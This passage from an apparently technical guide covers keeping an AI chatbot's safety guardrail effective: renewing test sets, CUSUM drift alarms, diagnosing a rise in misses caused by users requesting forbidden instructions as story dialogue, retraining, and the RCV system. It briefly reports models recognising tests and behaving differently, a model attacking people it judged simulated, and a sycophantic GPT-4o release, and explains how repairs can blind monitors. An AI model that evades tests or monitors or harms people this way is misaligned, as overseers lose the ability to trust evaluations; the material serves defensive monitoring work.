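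This weakens the main advantage of a fixed test set. A change in the score still comes from the system, but a new model may have become better at recognising the stored items without behaving any differently with real users.

A small classifier that scores users' messages does not recognise that it is being tested, but test results can still be misleading for a guardrail that reads the protected model's replies. If the model recognises the test and refuses nearly every harmful request, the guardrail has almost nothing to block, and a broken one will look fine. The operator can avoid this by storing harmful replies and sending them straight to the guardrail. A guardrail that is itself a language model might also recognise a test, but these studies examined models doing tasks, not serving as guardrails.

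The operator can also make stored items harder to recognise by taking them from real conversations, typing errors and irrelevant details included. It should then compare the results with audit labels on similar live conversations, much as OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. A test failure is still informative even if the model seems to have thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such failures as important evidence, because the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated.

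OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using static tests to measure known risks, together with monitoring during training and deployment and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour.

### Renewing the test set

An operator needs old items to compare versions over time and new ones to represent current users. The 2,300 items in the running example's test set could be divided like this:

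| Part | Violations | Acceptable conversations | Source | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100 | 500 | Reference period | None |
| Rotating part | 150 | 1,500 | Recent audit samples | A quarter of it every three months |
| Known failures | 50 | None | User reports, incidents and outside testers | As new ones arrive |

The operator should report the three parts separately, because if it pooled them, a batch of harder items would make it look as if the guardrail's performance had declined. The core's texts never change, but the policy's owners may need to relabel some of them when the intent changes.

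New violations for the rotating part should include both those the guardrail caught and those it missed, in the same proportion as in live traffic (nine caught for every one missed in the example). If the operator added only misses, the current guardrail would fail every new item, and the next version would almost certainly seem better. Even a proportional batch is useful mainly for testing the next version, because it mostly repeats what the audit has already measured about the current one.

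The gap between the miss rates on the test set and in the audit shows how outdated the test set has become. In the example, four weeks of audit labels would measure a 10% miss rate to within about two percentage points. If the miss rate is 31% in the audit but still 10% on the core, the core no longer represents the violations people attempt.

How often to replace items depends on how fast behaviour changes. The frozen detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* lost about 0.6 percentage points a month. Under the schedule in the table, items stay for a year and are six months old on average, so at that pace the rotating part would understate the miss rate by three or four points. For a clause that attracts jailbreaks, replacing a quarter of the items every month would reduce the error to about one point.

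A test item that the guardrail always passes can still reveal a future fault. The operator has better reason to retire an item if nothing in recent traffic resembles it, if it has become public, or if engineers have used it to train the guardrail. The operator should archive retired items and run them once a year, because old attack methods can return.

Incidents are a good source of new tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use.

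Staff who wrote the stored tests tend to share the same blind spots, so the operator should also commission outside reviews. OpenAI has invited four organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, the research organisation Transluce, is to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

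A smaller operator can hire testers for a few days, once or twice a year and after major launches. It should give them the written policy but not the stored items, then check how many of the failures they find are already covered by the stored set. If they find 20 kinds of failure and the set has examples of only 12, it lacks 40% of the kinds they found. The operator then adds the other eight to the known failures and can search its logs for signs that users found them first.

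## Finding the cause of an alarm and repairing the guardrail

Suppose the CUSUM in the running example reaches 8. People label the rest of that day's band and, after a second check, count 40 misses among its 500 conversations instead of the usual 10. The guardrail now lets through about 30 more violations a day than it did when it was approved. A faulty update, a new kind of request or a change in how people apply the policy could each explain the increase, and each needs a different repair.

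### Five questions in order

One workable order of questions starts with the causes that are quickest to check and easiest to undo.

| Question | Evidence | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the monitor working? | A second person's labels for the apparent misses, the judge's scores on its anchor set, a count of unscored conversations | Fix the pipeline or the labelling |
| Did a version change? | The release log, item-by-item scores on the fixed test set | Roll back, or re-set the threshold |
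| Did the traffic mix change? | Labels on conversations unlike those in the reference period | Re-set the threshold, or retrain on the new kind |
| Did error rates change on familiar conversations? | Labels on kinds of conversation that were already common | Collect new labels and retrain |
| Did the policy's meaning change? | The owners' new labels for stored borderline examples | Rewrite the policy, then relabel and retrain |

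*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for credit-scoring models. The framework first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a drop in performance, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest of the drop to the model. The last step is weak because it also attributes to the model anything the earlier tests fail to measure. A guardrail's operator should look for direct evidence on every question.

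The third and fourth questions are the hardest to separate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in the error rate into three parts:

*E*<sub>new</sub> − *E*<sub>old</sub> = (*A* − *E*<sub>old</sub>) + (*B* − *A*) + (*E*<sub>new</sub> − *B*)

*E*<sub>old</sub> and *E*<sub>new</sub> are the error rates in the old and new periods. *A* and *B* are the old and new error rates on only the kinds of item that are common in both periods. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. If the first part is large, Maryland has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, and giving those groups more weight in training may be enough. If the second part is large, similar people have different chances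 of having a job in the two states, so the model needs new labels or new information about each person. If the third part is large, Maryland has people of kinds that were rare in the training data, and somebody has to survey them.

The method assumes that the model has not changed. A software update would appear in the second part and look like a change in the correct labels, so it makes sense to check first whether the model's version has changed.

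*WATCH* (2025) tries to separate the same causes by running two monitors in parallel, one of which tracks only inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor doesn't, the correct labels have probably changed. This inference is weak for a guardrail, because a few dozen new violations among 100,000 conversations would hardly change the input monitor's reading.

### Limiting the harm in the meantime

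Diagnosis can take days, and the operator may want to protect users in the meantime. Suppose that three weeks before the alarm, the company launched a "story mode" for writing fiction, which handles 3,000 conversations a day. As the newest feature, it is an obvious possible cause.

| Interim measure | Misses prevented a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole band | 40 | 460 more acceptable conversations blocked |
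| Have people review the band before the chatbot answers | 40 | About 8 hours of work, and a wait for 460 acceptable users |
| Switch off story mode | Unknown until somebody finds the cause | Almost 3,000 conversations lost |

Blocking the band raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.46%, just under the limit of 1.5%. It stops one violation for every 11.5 acceptable conversations it blocks, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

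With human review, users whose requests are acceptable avoid a refusal but have to wait. On the social network Bluesky, the median time to label a post was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for "rude", a label that relies more on people, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). Labelling rude posts isn't urgent, so a chatbot's operator could review requests much faster, but only with reviewers on duty around the clock.

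Review also takes more work if the change is large. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that act only when they are confident and otherwise abstain, for instance by deferring to a person. In one test, requests that the system wasn't built to handle rose to 30% of traffic, and the share of its decisions that were right fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored this to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of traffic itself. When the correct labels changed instead, reweighting couldn't help because the old data didn't reflect the change. Fresh labels restored accuracy after a mild change, but the system abstained on about half the traffic. After a change twice as severe, it abstained on everything.

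In the running example, the operator chooses human review because the reviewers' decisions also provide labels for the diagnosis and the repair. The measure should expire after two weeks unless somebody renews it.

### Working through the alarm

The labellers first reported 43 misses, and a second person confirmed 40 of them. The number of scored conversations matches the number received, and no score is empty, so the monitor is working. If scores had been missing, the operator would have had to treat the gap as an outage of the guardrail as well as the monitor.

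The release log shows no change to the guardrail, its prompt or its token limit. The guardrail's scores on the fixed test set match last month's, within the usual variation, so an unannounced update is also unlikely. If an update had caused the alarm, the operator would have rolled it back, or reset the threshold if the guardrail still ranked items well. A rollback can take time, as when OpenAI needed around 24 hours to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without destabilising the service.

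To check the traffic mix, an engineer trains a model to tell recent conversations from old ones, and it picks out mostly story mode. The band now looks like this:

| | Conversations | Misses | Miss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story mode | 200 | 34 | 17% |
| Everything else | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Whole band | 500 | 40 | 8% |

In the formula, *A* and *B* are both 2%, so the third part accounts for the whole rise of six percentage points. The 2% is uncertain, since 6 misses in 300 labels are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. The guardrail may have become slightly worse on familiar conversations, but story mode must explain most of the rise.

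A person still has to read the conversations to find the cause of an alarm. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes an automated search for the subgroups where performance got worse and the variables that might explain it, but leaves a human expert to confirm the root cause. Here the expert finds that users ask for forbidden instructions as lines of dialogue in a story. With labels on blocked conversations as well, the expert can see that the guardrail catches 54 of 60 familiar violations a day (90%) but only 6 of 40 in story mode (15%).

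This also answers the fourth question, because error rates on familiar conversations haven't clearly changed. If the extra misses had been ordinary small talk with a snowflake emoji, the old training labels for such messages would have been wrong, and the operator would have had to replace them before retraining.

Finally, the policy's owners re-label a set of borderline examples and read the 34 misses. They agree that instructions that would work outside the story are violations, but scenes that only mention the act are not. Their intent hasn't changed, but the written policy never mentioned fiction, so they add a sentence to cover it.

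A real change of intent takes more work, because stored labels also become outdated. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides each new case by comparing it with similar past ones. When the policy changes, moderators retrieve the past cases that the change might affect and update their labels and reasons. The operator could instead use a classifier that reads the policy along with each item, such as *CoPE* (2025), so that a rewritten policy takes effect without retraining. The operator would still have to relabel the test set to check whether the classifier applies the new text correctly.

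### Choosing a repair

Leest and colleagues recommend estimating how much performance each possible repair would recover before choosing one. After five days, the reviewers have found about 170 missed violations in story mode, and labels on blocked conversations have added 30 more examples. The engineers use half of these 200 examples for retraining and the other half for testing. They train one version on story mode alone and another on a mixture of old and new examples.

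| Per day | Current guardrail | Retrained on story mode only | Retrained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar violations missed, of 60 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Story-mode violations missed, of 40 | 34 | 4 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 16% | 12% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The first retrained version is better on story mode but gets some cases wrong that the guardrail used to handle correctly, and its miss rate exceeds the 15% limit. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a model's performance on its original data can change unpredictably after retraining on shifted data, even if the correct labels stay the same. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a system that guards against this with a frozen set of examples that never enters training. The system rejects any retrained version that does worse on the frozen set, however well it does on recent data. The core of the running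 example's test set can serve the same purpose.

The operator releases the version trained on the mixture. Making the lower threshold permanent would also meet the limits, but it would block about 260 more acceptable conversations a day than the retrained version. The lower threshold also catches every miss only because all the misses in this example fall in the band.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

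Sandoval and Topcu automated much of this process in a system called Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV). It leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds two small estimators that read the classifier's internal state. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The verdicts need separate estimators because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something acceptable. Two estimators gave higher adherence than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

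RCV reverses a classifier's verdict when an estimator puts the probability that the verdict is wrong above 50%. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Over-blocking fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to seven percentage points in the other three.

The same estimates drive the monitor. For each kind of verdict, RCV counts how often the estimated probability of being right falls below 50% and below 95%, and a CUSUM on each count raises an alarm if such cases become more common than in the reference period. The rest of the process works as follows:

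1. People or an LLM judge label 300 recent items, and the system refits its estimators to them.
2. The system tests the new estimators on another 300 labelled items. It accepts them only if recall is at most five percentage points below its level before the drift, and over-blocking at most five points above.
3. If they fail, the system adds another 300 labels and tries again, up to four attempts in total.
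4. If all four attempts fail, engineers fine-tune the classifier itself.

To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu withheld ten categories of harm from the estimators' training. They mixed one category at a time into recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic and about 420 items from it had arrived. In a separate test of repair, refitting the estimators was enough in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, refitting was enough in 87.

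These results are less impressive than they sound. Of the 79 accepted repairs, 44 improved recall, 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. An episode could count as repaired even if the repair achieved nothing, as long as performance was within the tolerance. With 300 test items, the standard error of recall was three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning on one of the failed episodes, but the refitted estimators passed on a larger test set without fine-tuning.

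An alarm at 11.5% would also come much too late for many guardrails. The story-mode violations make up 0.04% of traffic, almost 300 times less. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift, which would mean almost one false alarm a day at 100,000 conversations a day. A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, with no false alarms. The five-point tolerance is also loose. In the running example, it would permit a false-positive rate of 6%, or about 6,000 wrongful blocks a day.

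The tests simulated drift with one new category at a time, in English exchanges of a single message and reply. Only one classifier went through the full process. GPT-5-Nano, the LLM judge whose kappas with human labels were 0.838 and 0.766, supplied the labels treated as correct. Measured against the human labels instead, RCV's corrections improved four of the six combinations and made two worse. The system needs access to the classifier's internals, which operators who rent a guardrail rarely have. A version that used only the classifier's score caught far fewer of the missed violations.

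RCV does not determine what caused an alarm. This worked in the experiments because the cause was always new traffic, but if a faulty software update caused the alarm, the same procedure could train the estimators to compensate for the fault.

### Repairs that hide the problem

A repair can stop the alarm while the violations continue. This happens most simply when the operator updates the reference period to include the drift. If the operator in the running example accepted 8% as the normal band rate, a CUSUM designed to detect a fourfold rise would then be set for 32%, or 160 misses a day, which is more than all the violations users currently attempt.

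RCV's design has this weakness. After each accepted repair, it adds the new category to its reference traffic and uses the performance it has just measured as the standard for the next repair. Four repairs that each used the full tolerance could therefore lower recall from about 81% at the start to 61% without failing a test. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, the longest series reached four repairs, and attack material then made up 54% of the reference traffic. The fifth campaign, on fraud, raised no alarm, so nobody labelled anything and it is unknown whether fraud did any harm.

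Making the alarm less sensitive has a similar effect. If an engineer excluded story mode from the monitor because it "always looks odd", the rest of the band would show a normal 2% while 34 violations a day got through.

Retraining a guardrail on its own decisions is riskier because it can look like a real repair. The guardrail in the example passes 34 of the 40 daily violations in story mode, so it would add them to its training data as acceptable. The method worked in *JailbreaksOverTime* when attacks changed slowly and the first month's data had human labels. With only one week of human labels and retraining every two months, the detector caught 96.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% without retraining. If retrained on human labels, it would have caught 99.7%. Even the well-trained version caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two computer-generated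 types it had never seen.

Some repairs reduce misses by blocking more content, both harmful and harmless. Xin and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifier on 800 selected examples, which raised recall on DynaHate from 71% to 85%. Judging by their figures, the share of harmless comments it flagged also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Accuracy still improved because most of the comments were toxic. On the news comments, the same method raised recall without flagging more harmless comments, so the trade-off is avoidable. An operator can tell which result it got only by measuring both error rates.

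### Recording the case

The record should include the evidence for each of the five answers, the interim measure with its expiry date, and the error rates before and after the repair. It should also include an estimate of when the problem began, starting from the last time the CUSUM score was 0. Searching the story-mode logs back to the launch can show whether violations began earlier. The violations kept for testing go into the test set as known failures.

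The operator then corrects the list of assumptions behind the approval. The old list covered this risk with the assumption "The chatbot can only answer questions", but the sign of failure listed for it was a new tool in the configuration. Story mode is not a tool, so its launch prompted no review.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Next review |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has only the tools and modes that people tested with the guardrail | Its configuration lists a new tool or mode | Every release |
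| Violations in fiction resemble the ones used for retraining | Misses exceed 5% of a week's band labels from story mode | Monthly |

Sometimes none of the five questions leads to a cause, and the next few hundred labels look normal again. The engineer should record such an alarm as unexplained, not as false. If several unexplained alarms concern the same clause, a slow decline or a patient attacker may be causing them, and someone should label a larger sample for that clause.
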